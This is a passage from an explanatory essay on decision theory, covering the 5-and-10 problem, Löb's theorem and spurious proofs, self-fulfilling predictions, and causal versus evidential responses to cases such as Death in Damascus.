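*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to step 2 because the agent might first find a proof that favours the $10, and it can't prove that this won't happen. This is correct for an agent that acts on whichever proof it finds first, but Demski and Garrabrant's program ignores proofs that favour the $10. If it finds a different proof that favours the $5, it still takes the $5, and P is still true. The post's reply is that an agent built to look for one particular statement is not very interesting. Demski and Garrabrant admit as much when they say they "slightly cheated" by having the program take the $10 by default and the $5 only if it finds a proof that favours it.

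Step 4 requires the agent to prove that if it proves P, then P is true. This follows from the agent's code. A commenter on *pitfalls with proofs* objects that the agent would have to prove that everything it proves is true, which no consistent system of this kind can do, but step 4 requires this only for P.

The theorem also covers proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) develops a version for agents with limited resources. We still don't know in general how long a search must be for such arguments to work. Levine lists as an open problem how many symbols the proof of φ may need, given the length of the proof of □φ → φ.

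### Why the order of the proofs matters

A fairer program would search for any proof that compares the two bills and take the bill favoured by the first proof it finds. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it can read each bill's value from the world program. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that spurious proofs can also be short, and don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict.

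Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, shows how this can happen to an agent that uses a form of updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent checks a proof supplied by a separate program and, if the proof is valid and shows that some act is best, does that act. The world returns 5 if the agent does act 1 and 10 otherwise. The program looks only for a proof of "if the agent does act 1, the world returns 5, and if it does not, the world returns at most 5". If the program finds such a proof, the agent does act 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists. The agent finds the proof valid, does act 1, and gets 5 instead of 10.

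That program is deliberately perverse, but Slepnev points out that a designer could create the same problem by accident. Suppose the world has to do a long calculation before it returns the 10. A genuine proof that the other act is better has to include the whole calculation. The spurious proof can skip it, because the agent will never do that act, so this proof stays about as short as before. A program that looks first at acts with short proofs may then find the spurious one. Slepnev adds that if the long calculation gave 0 instead of 10, the agent might do the right act because of a spurious proof.

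His agent from 2010 is safer because it doesn't stop at the first proof. Suppose it faced the two bills and had proved both "if I take the $10, I get $10" and "if I take the $10, I get $0". It could then prove that it won't take the $10, and therefore that taking the $10 yields a trillion dollars. It would then take the $10, so its proof that it won't would be false. If the proof system proves only truths, then, the agent can't find the spurious $0 proof, as long as it finds the correct $10 proof with enough of its search left to complete these further steps. A commenter on the 2010 post thought the agent would fail only in a world so complicated that the proofs got too long.

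Nesov finds the same weakness in Newcomb's problem. Let A be the number of boxes the agent takes and U the amount it gets. The agent should find this pair of statements, which hold for any agent that takes one or two boxes:

[A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000] and [A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000]

But if the agent in fact takes both boxes, this pair is also true:

[A = 1 ⇒ U = 0] and [A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000]

Nesov imagines a contrived proof system that lists the second pair at the very beginning. An agent that acts on it takes both boxes, makes both statements true, and gets $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 it could have had. The agent treats the contents of the opaque box as depending on its act, so its reason for taking both boxes differs from the one causal decision theory gives. It would have taken one box if it had found the other pair first.

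Nesov concludes that a proof system must be correct and also "natural" enough to reach the genuine statements before the spurious ones. To ensure this, he proposes a diagonal rule, which makes the agent do the opposite of any prediction about its own act that it derives early in its search.

### Why the proof system stays consistent

An agent that takes the $5 can prove "if I take the $10, I get $0" without its proof system being inconsistent, because the statement is not false. The agent can also prove "if I take the $10, I get $10". Together, the two statements imply only that it will not take the $10, which is true. They would lead to a contradiction only if the system could also prove that the agent takes the $10.

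*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that a search for a proof of a false hypothesis will always fail in a sound system, meaning one that proves only truths. But when programs reason about each other, a hypothesis may be true only if the search for its proof succeeds. P is such a hypothesis, because if the agent found no proof, it would take the $10 and P would be false. Löb's theorem settles whether a proof exists, which soundness alone cannot do.

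The same mechanism can lead to a good result. Levine describes a program called FairBot that plays the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, a proof that both cooperate would make them both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. FairBot benefits because it looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, which is good for it, while the agent that takes the $5 looks for a proof that would commit it to the worse bill.

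Because everything the agent proves is true, checking its conclusions for errors won't reveal the problem. In the discussion of the 2010 post, a commenter imagines an agent that relies on a program that estimates how likely mathematical statements are. The agent gets 1,000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2. The program gives a probability of 99% to "act 1 yields 1" and to "act 2 yields 5". The agent does act 2, and both statements are then true. The program would score very well if graded on how much probability it gives to falsehoods, even though the agent got 995 less by relying on it. Demski and Garrabrant likewise say that the agent with the two bills cannot correct its error by thinking for longer.

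### The objection that people just take the $10

In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's post *Decision Theory*, Konstantin Surkov objected that people also reason about their own actions and take the $10 without difficulty. He asked which part of this could not be formalized. Demski replied that the choice is easy if you know how to separate yourself from the world and consider only external consequences, such as which bill you end up with. A programmer could build this separation into an agent, so that it reasoned about itself differently from everything else. The problem arises when an agent reasons about itself fully, as part of the world.

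In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant take the two bills to show that we don't understand how an agent should work out the consequences of an act it won't take, even when it knows everything else about the world. They aren't worried that future machines will fail by inferring their own actions. The answer seems obvious to us because we look at the problem from outside, where we can replace one agent with another and see what each would get, which the agent itself can't do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) similarly wrote in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that nobody had yet given a fully satisfactory formal account of how to reason about acts an agent won't take.

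Surkov is right about people, but he doesn't explain how they evaluate the bill they won't take. A designer would need that explanation to copy them.

### What the argument needs

The argument requires an agent that is certain of whatever it proves and that compares its acts using material conditionals. Without material conditionals, step 3 fails, because the agent's not taking the $10 no longer implies that it would get nothing by taking it. Causal decision theory allows an agent to value the $10 bill at $10 whatever it expects to do. Such an agent would take the $10 even if it seemed to have proved that it would take the $5, so no sound system could prove that it takes the $5.

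The agent must also compare the act it will do with acts it won't do. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's note from a 2013 workshop, contrasts Slepnev's design with an agent that does an act only if it has proved that the act achieves a fixed goal. Suppose the goal is to get at least $7. If the agent proved that taking the $5 would achieve this, it would take the $5 and miss the goal, so a sound system can't contain such a proof. The agent acts only on a statement of the form "if I do this, I achieve the goal" about the act it really does, so the statement can't be true merely because its "if" part is false.

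Fallenstein shows that the problem affects both ideal maximizers and what he calls a "meliorizer", which has a fallback act and departs from it only if it can prove that another act is better. This matters because realistic agents can rarely prove that an act is the best one available. If the fallback is to take the $10, a meliorizer may prove that taking the $10 would yield only $1, and so take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant's program is a meliorizer.

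Löb's theorem depends on the three facts about provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the theorem makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent when agents can form self-referential sentences. It proposes two logics that avoid the theorem. This argument would not apply to an agent that used one of them, but the agent could still choose wrongly if it came to believe for some other reason that it would take the $5.

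Adding a little uncertainty often doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent 95% sure it faces the two bills can make the same mistake within that 95%. Having the agent follow its proofs only 99.9% of the time would help more. *Pitfalls with proofs* acknowledges that this can block the argument, but also quotes Demski's complaint that the fix is unprincipled. By ordinary standards, an agent improves its beliefs by tying them more closely to what it can prove, but here doing so would lead it to choose worse.

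In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, a reader suggested that the agent should always leave itself a tiny chance of taking the other bill. Finding a proof that the $10 yields nothing would then not make that conclusion true, because the agent would sometimes take the $10 and get $10. Garrabrant replied that such an agent really does take the $10 now and then, rather than just being uncertain. He also described a case in which the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they take different bills. Even if the agent ignores proofs about its own act, it may prove that its twin takes the $5, and hence that taking the $10 would yield nothing. Garrabrant's agent takes the $5 whenever its proofs conflict, which is enough for the proof about the twin to follow by Löb's theorem. The reader answered that if each twin had its own small chance of taking the other bill, neither could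 prove that they would match.

The argument doesn't apply to an agent that gives each of its acts a nonzero probability and never proves which one it will choose. Such an agent never proves that it won't take the $10, so it can't use that to prove arbitrary claims about what would happen if it did. It could still badly misjudge what the $10 would bring. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats the spurious proof as one form of a failure that also affects agents that learn their beliefs.

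## Predictions that make themselves true or false

Proof is only one way for an agent to get a belief about its own act. It could also learn the belief from experience or hear it from a reliable friend. Wherever the belief comes from, we can treat it as an input to the decision. A prediction goes in, an act comes out, and the two may or may not agree. With the $5 and $10 bills, an agent can respond to a prediction in four ways:

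| How the agent responds | Act if it predicts the $5 | Act if it predicts the $10 | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $10 regardless | $10 | $10 | The $10 |
| Takes the $5 regardless | $5 | $5 | The $5 |
| Does whatever it predicts | $5 | $10 | Both |
| Does the opposite | $10 | $5 | Neither |

A prediction that comes true when the agent believes it and acts on it is called a fixed point, after the mathematical term for an input that a function returns unchanged. An agent that takes the $10 whatever it predicts has one fixed point, and its self-prediction does no harm. An agent that does the opposite of what it predicts has none, so it can never predict its choice correctly. An agent that does whatever it predicts has two, one of which is the prediction that it will take the worse bill.

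### The agent who does the opposite

*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) gives the classic account of an agent that defies predictions. Scriven started from public forecasts that defeat themselves, and noticed that a forecast can do this without being announced. For example, a driver whose insurer turns him down can infer that the insurer expects him to crash. He may then drive more carefully and prove the insurer wrong.

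Scriven calls a person "contrapredictive" if he values surprising the predictor more than the difference between his best and worst options. With a $10 bill and a $5 bill, that difference is $5. Suppose the predictor expects him to take the $10, and surprising the predictor is worth $6 to him. Taking the $5 bill is then worth $11 to him, so he takes it. If surprise is worth only $3, taking the $5 bill is worth $8, so he takes the $10 as predicted.

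Now suppose the predictor keeps its forecast secret, but the chooser knows what information the predictor has and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied that he would take the $10, he would work this out and take the $5 instead. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or none at all. Secrecy doesn't help here as it would with ordinary self-defeating announcements, because the predictor has no correct forecast to keep secret.

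A chooser who can work out the forecast can avoid it and prove the predictor wrong every time. Choosing at random is less effective, because with n options the predictor will still guess right one time in n on average.

An agent that predicts itself always has the predictor's information, because it is the predictor. Scriven discusses this case only briefly and refers to Donald MacKay, who argued that nobody can believe a prediction of his own choice, whoever makes it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a similar agent called Bob, who does an act if someone gives it a probability below 50% and otherwise doesn't. If Bob makes the predictions himself, he may be unable to rebel. He might form an intention, be unable to avoid correctly predicting that he will act on it, and then do so.

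Bob's case is also relevant to Joyce's claim that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always a fallacy. If Bob enjoys defying predictions, what he or others expect him to do affects how much he will enjoy each act. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* concludes that he makes no mistake by taking those expectations into account. He can still get what he wants, even though he may never know what he will do. The person who valued surprise at $6 ended up with an outcome worth $11 to him, rather than the $10 he would have had by doing what the predictor expected.

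Contrariness is more costly to an agent that wants only money but is programmed to act against its predictions. Whenever it predicts that it will take the $10, it takes the $5. An agent with Nesov's diagonal rule could do this if it ever derived the correct prediction.

### What the paradox of predictability shows

Scriven thought he had found a limit on how well we can predict people, although he noted that it is easy to program a computer to do the opposite of what someone predicts. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, accept that such agents can prove their predictors wrong but think Scriven drew the wrong conclusion.

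In one thought experiment, a predictor has to write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time. A second system then reads the slip and picks the other number. If P is the prediction and A is the second system's act, the prediction is correct only if P = A. But A = not-P, so a correct prediction would require P = not-P, which has no solution.

Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The second system will then pick 1, and everyone can know this in advance, including the predictor. But the predictor can't write 1 on the slip without making it false, because the second system would then pick 0.

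In a single agent, the slip corresponds to the beliefs the agent reacts to. The agent might hold a correct prediction in a part of its mind that doesn't influence the choice. But if it reacts to every belief it has about its act, it cannot hold a correct prediction.

Rummens and Cuypers contrast the predictor with an imaginary observer outside the universe who knows its laws and initial state. If the universe is deterministic, this observer can always work out what the second system will do, because the system can't react to the forecast. Scriven was therefore wrong to infer that the information must be false or must leave the act open. The information can determine the act even though no predictor inside the universe can use it to give a correct answer. Even a contrary agent could not defy the outside observer, because the observer predicts whatever the agent does, and defying the prediction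 would mean doing something else.

Some of Scriven's critics, including David Lewis and Jane Richardson, thought the outcome depends on who calculates faster. The predictor forecasts that the chooser will take the $10, sees that the chooser will react by taking the $5, changes its forecast to match, and so on until one of them runs out of time. Rummens and Cuypers answer that a real prediction has to come some time before the act, and once the predictor has to commit at a set time, the chooser can always respond. An agent predicting itself could go back and forth in the same way, and which bill it took would depend on when it stopped.

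The paradox resembles a result in computer science that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop running. In both cases, we assume that a perfect predictor exists, then build something that consults the predictor about itself and does the opposite of what is predicted. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* suggests that we should accept that some acts can't be predicted in this way, and that this isn't very worrying. It would be stranger if predictions were always accurate even when they affect what they predict.

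The result does not depend on free will, and it does not show that a self-prediction must fail. Rummens and Cuypers mention Alvin Goldman's example of a person who reads a book that correctly describes his whole life, including his reading of it. They allow that such a book could exist, but only if he then fulfils every prediction he reads. They regard this as a quirky exception and expect most equations of the form P = f(P), where the act depends on the prediction, to have no solution.

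This is probably too pessimistic. Three of the four possible responses to the two bills have a fixed point. With n possible acts, the share of possible responses with no fixed point is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which rises from 25% when n is 2 to about 37% when n is large. This count doesn't show how common each response is, but a settled preference that doesn't depend on the prediction is enough to give an agent a fixed point.

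Predictions of a probability or a percentage can also come true after people have reacted to them. Herbert Simon showed that a pollster who knows how voters respond to a published forecast can sometimes find a forecast that will be exactly right. If the vote varies smoothly with the forecast, the two must agree somewhere between 0 and 100%. Scriven points out that this fails if the response jumps. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote, but 4% of all voters abandon her if a poll predicts that she will win. She then gets 48% if the poll puts her above 50%, and 52% if it doesn't, so no published figure is right. Bob's response also jumps at 50%, so giving a probability instead of a definite forecast doesn't help.

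### Two consistent predictions and one better act

Rummens and Cuypers call an agent that does whatever it predicts a "fatalist". Its equation is P = P, so any prediction it adopts will be correct. If someone else supplies the prediction, they control what the agent does. If the agent makes the prediction itself, its act depends on whatever led it to that prediction.

An agent that learns from experience can end up in a position similar to the fatalist's, even if nobody designed it that way. Suppose it faces the two bills every day and uses its own record to estimate what each is worth. Because of a bad early guess, it thinks that taking the $10 would probably get it nothing. So it takes the $5 each day and gradually comes to expect that it always will. Since it never takes the $10, it never gets the evidence that would correct its guess.

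The agent could equally have learned that it always takes the $10 and gets $10, and that belief would also come true every day. Both beliefs are fixed points, so predicting itself perfectly does not make an agent take the better bill.

This version of the problem involves no proof, and the agent doesn't have to be certain of anything. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that it will take the $5, and thinks it would get $1 on average by taking the $10. It expects to make 0.999 × $5 + 0.001 × $1 = $4.996 that day. If it valued the $10 correctly, it would expect to make $5.005. The difference is less than a cent, so the mistake would barely show up in a check of its overall forecasts. Yet the mistake costs the agent $5 a day. It could discover this by taking the $10 once, but it expects that to cost it $4.

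In this example, the self-prediction helps preserve the bad estimate but doesn't create it. An agent that is nearly sure it won't take the $10 gains little accuracy from correctly predicting what would happen if it did. An agent that valued the $10 at $10 whatever it expected to do would have only one fixed point. Even if it started out believing that it always takes the $5, it would take the $10 and learn that it was wrong.

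An agent might solve this by examining each fixed point and choosing the best. It would compare a world in which it expects to take the $5 and does so with a world in which it expects to take the $10 and does so. This stops the agent from settling for the first consistent prediction it finds, and it gives the right answer if the agent knows that it would have $10 in the second world. But the agent with the bad estimate doesn't know that, and it can't learn from the comparison what an untaken act is worth.

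### The principle of satisfying foreknowledge

There is an argument that a rational agent could never foresee taking the $5. Suppose an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, and knows before choosing that it will do A and what the result will be. If some other act had a higher expected utility, the agent would do that instead, and so would not have known that it would do A. The agent can therefore foresee an act only if every alternative is worse. This is the principle of satisfying foreknowledge. It requires only that the agent has no reason to depart from the foreseen act, not that the act leads to the best possible result.

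In the first of three examples of this principle, an agent knows that one of three boxes contains $100 and the others are empty. Suppose it foresees that it will open box 1 and find nothing. The money must then be in one of the other two boxes, each worth $50 on average, so it will open one of those instead. This contradicts what it foresaw, so it can't have had that foreknowledge. The only result it can foresee is finding the $100.

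In the second example, one box contains a bomb, one is empty and one contains $100. The agent may foresee that it will open box 1 and find nothing, because each of the other boxes would then have a 50% chance of containing the bomb. In the third, all the boxes are empty, but the agent believes that one contains $100. It can't foresee opening an empty box, for the same reason as in the first example, and it can't open a full one because there are none. So it can't foresee the result.

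The principle is too strict about ties. An agent choosing between two $10 bills may foresee that it will take the one on the left, and it has no reason to change its mind, since the other is just as good. The argument shows only that no alternative can be better, not that every alternative must be worse.

In the first example, knowing its own act gives the agent no information about the money. The agent changes its mind because it has learned that box 1 is empty, which it could have learned without predicting anything about itself. The principle doesn't help the agent find the $100 either. It limits what anyone could truthfully tell the agent about its future, just as the contrary agent limits what a predictor can truthfully write on the slip.

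The most serious difficulty is that the argument assumes the agent still has sensible expected utilities for the acts it knows it won't do. A causal decision theorist meets this assumption when choosing between the two bills, since it values the $10 at $10 whatever it expects to do. It therefore can't foresee taking the $5, and the principle holds for it.

But the agent that learned a bad estimate thinks the $10 is worth only $1. It foresees taking the $5, compares this with every alternative, and finds the $5 better, so it satisfies the principle while taking the worse bill. So does an agent that derives "if I take the $10, I get nothing" from the fact that it won't take the $10. The argument shows only that a foreseen act must look best by the estimates the agent has after foreseeing it. If foreseeing the act can distort those estimates, passing this test does not show that the act is good.

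Even accurate estimates may not lead to the best result. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can foresee only the poorer outcome, taking both boxes and getting $1,000. If it foresees this, it knows the opaque box is empty, so taking that box alone would get it nothing. It can't foresee taking only the opaque box and getting $1,000,000, because it would then take both to get $1,001,000. Whether this counts against the principle or only against causal decision theory depends on which theory of choice is right.

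### Planning and predicting as a loop

In both the proof and the learning versions of the five-and-ten problem, the agent misjudges an act it doesn't take. A self-fulfilling prediction can also lead to a worse result without this mistake, if the agent acts now because of what it expects to choose later.

This possibility came up in forum discussions in 2025 and 2026 about how closely planning and predicting are related. One view is that they are quite different kinds of mental work. On this view, a plan can feel like a prediction because the human brain uses some of its predictive machinery to control the body, but this is an accident of evolution, and a better-designed mind would have no reason to mix the two. If so, "I will stay calm" may be an instruction rather than a belief about the future, and someone can adopt it without deceiving themselves.

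On the opposing view, any mind facing a large enough choice has to alternate between planning and predicting. A person writing an article can't compare every possible article, so she decides on its parts separately. To decide who the article is for, she needs to predict whether it will include a certain idea. But she has yet to decide whether to include that idea, and that decision depends partly on who she predicts the article will be for.

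How someone prepares for a project may depend on whether she expects it to be ambitious or modest. Suppose an ambitious article is worth 10 to a writer if she spends a week reading first, but only 2 if she doesn't, and a modest one is worth 5 either way. If she expects to write the modest article, she skips the reading, and the modest article is then the better choice. If she expects to write the ambitious one, she does the reading, and the ambitious article is then better. Either prediction would come true, and in either case she values both articles correctly after the first week.

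She can avoid the worse outcome by treating the reading and the article as one plan, which is worth 10 rather than 5. Predicting which article she will probably write and then preparing for that one would be a mistake, unless she has independent reason to think she couldn't carry out the ambitious plan. The example supports the view that complex planning requires predicting one's own choices, but not the view that planning and predicting are the same thing. If they were, she couldn't say that one of the two fixed points was better.

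### People who predict their own behaviour

Psychologists have tested whether predicting one's own behaviour changes it. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes a 1980 experiment by Steven Sherman in which some people predicted whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Of these, 49% said they would. When later asked to do it, 31% of the group agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not made a prediction. Sherman called such errors of prediction "self-erasing". The predictions were much too optimistic compared with what others did, but making them brought people's behaviour closer to what they had predicted.

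Greenwald and colleagues tried this with students before the 1984 American presidential election. They telephoned 62 who had not registered to vote and asked 32 of them, chosen at random, whether they expected to register by the deadline. Excluding students who claimed to have registered elsewhere, 20.8% of those who made a prediction registered, compared with 9.1% of the others. With so few students, this difference could easily be due to chance.

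The day before the election, they called 60 students who had registered. They asked 32 of them to predict whether they would vote, and all 32 said they would. According to the official records, 86.7% of this group voted, compared with 61.5% of the others. These figures again leave out claims the researchers couldn't check. The difference was barely statistically significant, and a standard correction for small samples would remove that significance. The callers also asked the students who predicted they would vote to give their most important reason, so the prediction may not have caused the whole effect.

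Later research gives a much smaller estimate. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests with about 55,000 participants. The average effect was small (*d* = 0.24), meaning that the average behaviour of the two groups differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. It fell to 0.15 after a correction for unpublished studies. The effect was 0.29 for questions that asked for a prediction and 0.12 for questions about intentions, but this difference was not statistically significant. The effect was also weaker for behaviour that is hard to carry out, so a prediction may help least with the kind of resolution that worries Vavova.

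Even these figures may be too high. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, a commentary on the review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) point out that the review included non-randomized studies. It found an effect of 0.29 for health behaviour, while their own review of randomized trials found 0.09. Part of the gap came from how the two reviews classified behaviour.

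*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updated the second review with newer trials. It found an average effect of 0.06 across 43 trials with over 104,000 people. The effect was −0.02, effectively zero, in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. Many of the questionnaires asked about attitudes or current behaviour, not just what people expected or intended to do, so the trials don't rule out an effect of self-prediction in particular. But they give good reason to doubt that the large differences in the early experiments are typical.

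When the experiments found an effect, it was mostly socially desirable, with people voting, exercising or giving blood more often. For risky or undesirable behaviour, Wood and colleagues found an average effect of −0.05, which was not statistically different from zero. Individual studies found effects in both directions. People ate less fatty food in one study and used more illegal drugs in another. Wood and colleagues did not confirm any of the main explanations for why asking people about their behaviour changes it.

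The predictions themselves may also have changed nothing. A student who hears "Do you expect that you will vote or not?" may decide on the spot to vote and report that decision as a prediction. If Moran is right about transparency, we should expect this. The question would then have prompted a choice, and the answer would express an intention rather than a belief based on evidence.

The experiments compared people who answered a question about what they would do with people who didn't, rather than people who expected to act well with people who expected to act badly. All the students who predicted whether they would vote expected to vote, so the experiment could not show what happens to someone who expects to stay at home. To test whether a bad self-prediction fulfils itself, researchers would have to give similar people different evidence about what they were going to do and see whether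 those who expected the worse act were more likely to choose it.

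## How probabilities for one's own acts affect the choice

If an agent is 70% sure it will take the $10, its act probability for taking the $10 is 70%. Evidential decision theory divides by the act probability to calculate how likely each outcome is given the act. Causal decision theory does not, but the act probability can still change what the agent believes about the world, and therefore which act looks better.

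### Acts with probability zero

In evidential decision theory, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

where the sum covers the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is the value of each. Since P(O | A) is P(O and A) divided by P(A), one might expect the score to depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to do A. Usually it doesn't. An agent that becomes more confident that it will do A normally raises P(O and A) in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. In Newcomb's problem, for example, taking one box has the same expected utility whether the agent thinks itself 1% or 99% likely to do it.

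The ratio fails only when the act's probability is zero. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 has no score for the $10. As Rabinowicz suggested, the agent might treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that it can have a probability conditional on an act it is sure it won't do. If it already had sensible conditional probabilities when it became certain, it can keep them. Arntzenius notes in *No Regrets* (2007) that an evidential decision theorist who does this will not regret a decision on learning that they have made it. But a program that reads its own code before evaluating the bills has no earlier conditional probabilities to keep.

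Another fix is for the agent to assign no probabilities to its own acts. Frank Ramsey, in a passage that Liu and Price quote, thought it evidently possible to have a degree of belief in q given p "without a definite degree of belief in p". An agent could then have probabilities for what it would get by taking each bill without having any for which bill it will take. The drawback, as in Hájek's choice of holidays, is that the agent can have no opinion about anything that depends on what it chooses.

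A designer could instead make sure that no act ever has probability zero, for example by having the agent assume that its hand might slip. But a slip may have different results from a deliberate choice. Suppose the agent expects to take the $10 bill only by slipping, and thinks such a slip has a 75% chance of tearing the bill and making it worthless. It then values taking the $10 bill at $2.50 and takes the $5 bill, although it would have got the full $10 by taking the $10 bill deliberately. The designer could avoid this mistake by having the agent sometimes pick a bill at random and take it deliberately, but the agent would then sometimes take the $5 bill.

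### Death in Damascus

A causal decision theorist starts by listing the states of the world that its act can't influence, such as what is already in a box. If K stands for such a state, the value of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

The act probability P(A) does not appear in this formula, and it makes no difference to the choice between the $5 and $10 bills. But if a predictor has already acted on its prediction of the agent's choice, P(K) depends on P(A).

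The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, as Death had planned. Suppose the man knows that Death keeps an appointment book, which names the city where Death will look for him. A reliable predictor filled in the book weeks ago. The man dies if he is in the city it names and lives if he is in the other.

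Suppose that living is worth 100 to him and dying 0, and that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever city he chooses. If a is the probability he gives to going to Aleppo, then

P(the book names Aleppo) = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

Staying in Damascus saves him if the book names Aleppo, so it is worth 10 + 80a. Going to Aleppo saves him if the book names Damascus, so it is worth 90 − 80a.

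| Probability he gives to going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | Aleppo |
| 0.25 | 70 | 30 | Aleppo |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 30 | 70 | Damascus |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | Damascus |

The more likely he thinks he is to go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks. He therefore acts like the contrary agent who does the opposite of what it predicts it will do, although he only wants to live and has no wish to defy anyone.

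An evidential decision theorist would not change his mind in this way. His chance of living is 10% given that he goes to Aleppo, and also 10% given that he goes to Damascus. Both acts are worth 10 to him whatever he expects to do, so the theory ranks them equally.

### Acts that remain best once chosen

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of evidential decision theory, proposed a test that addresses this kind of instability. As Skyrms explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that the act that would be the best news is not always the right one. He introduced the idea of a ratifiable act, one that is optimal if chosen, to handle such cases without giving up his own system. To test an act, the agent supposes that it is certain to choose that act, adjusts its other beliefs to match, and checks whether a different act now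 looks better.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes passes this test and taking one box fails it. The test is closely related to the principle of satisfying foreknowledge, because a causal decision theorist can foresee with certainty only an act that passes it.

In the Damascus case, neither act is ratifiable. If the man is certain he will go to Aleppo, staying in Damascus is worth 90 and going to Aleppo is worth 10, and the figures reverse if he is certain he will stay. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* discusses a rule that discards every act that isn't ratifiable and then picks the remaining act with the highest expected utility at the last moment of deliberation. Applied strictly, the rule discards both acts in this case and leaves none to pick.

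### Deliberating until the probabilities settle

Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation dynamics treats changes of mind as part of the decision. The agent works out the value of each act, adjusts the probabilities of its acts, and repeats both steps until it has no reason to make further changes. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) applies the theory to the man in Damascus. The man's adjustments should "seek the good", which here means raising the probability of whichever act currently looks better.

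Suppose he starts out 90% sure that he will go to Aleppo, and raises or lowers this probability by one percentage point for each point by which Aleppo looks better or worse than Damascus. Aleppo is worth 18 and Damascus 82, a difference of 64, so his probability falls to 26%. Now Aleppo looks better, and it rises to about 64%. It then moves to 41%, 55% and 47%, and gradually settles at 50%. If he made smaller adjustments, he would approach 50% without going back and forth. At 50%, he values both cities at 50 and has no reason to change his mind.

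The point at which the two cities are equally good depends on the payoffs. If the journey makes Aleppo worth 8 less to him, its value is 82 − 80a, and the two cities are equally good when a is 0.45 instead of 0.5. He then settles on being slightly more likely to stay.

Arntzenius and James Joyce both use Skyrms's theory to defend forms of causal decision theory. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities the agent has no reason to change. Arntzenius shows that at least one exists if the agent has finitely many acts and situations to consider and small changes in its probabilities lead to only small adjustments. Herbert Simon's pollster could find an accurate forecast for a similar reason.

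There may be several equilibria, some worse than others. Suppose a friendly predictor that is never wrong has put $10 in the left box if it predicted that the agent would take the left box, or $5 in the right box if it predicted the right. The other box is empty. If a is the probability the agent gives to taking the left box, the left box is worth 10a and the right box 5(1 − a). The left box looks better if a is above 1/3, and the right box if a is below 1/3. An agent that starts out thinking itself only 20% likely to take the left box will become more and more confident that it will take the right one, and will get $5.

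By the time this agent settles on the right box, it correctly believes that the left box is empty, and it has not relied on a spurious proof or a bad estimate. Yet it would have got $10 if it had started out more confident that it would take the left box. Arntzenius recognises that an agent may end up at a worse equilibrium, and requires an ideally rational agent to be at one that no other equilibrium improves on. This gives the better result, but it is hard to justify on causal grounds, because the predictor has already filled one of the boxes and changing the agent's beliefs cannot change which one.

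### What to do at an equilibrium

Arntzenius also discusses a case of Andy Egan's. Johnny can push a button that kills all psychopaths. Pushing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, since he would die too. Not pushing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but he would put the chance at 90% if he knew he would push the button, and at zero if he knew he wouldn't.

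At first, pushing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so Johnny decides to push. Once he is sure that he will, pushing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, and he regrets his decision. The equilibrium is where he thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that he is a psychopath, because pushing is then worth 0. For that to be so, he must think himself 10/99, or about 10%, likely to push. (These figures follow from the utilities and conditional probabilities that Arntzenius gives, though he prints slightly different results.)

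Egan argued that cases like Johnny's refute causal decision theory, because it implies that the agent should do something they confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. Armendt replies, about a similar example, that the theory implies this only while the agent has their initial beliefs, and that once they come to expect the worse outcome, it implies that they should refrain. On this view, Egan mistakenly applies the theory's earlier verdict to the agent's later beliefs.

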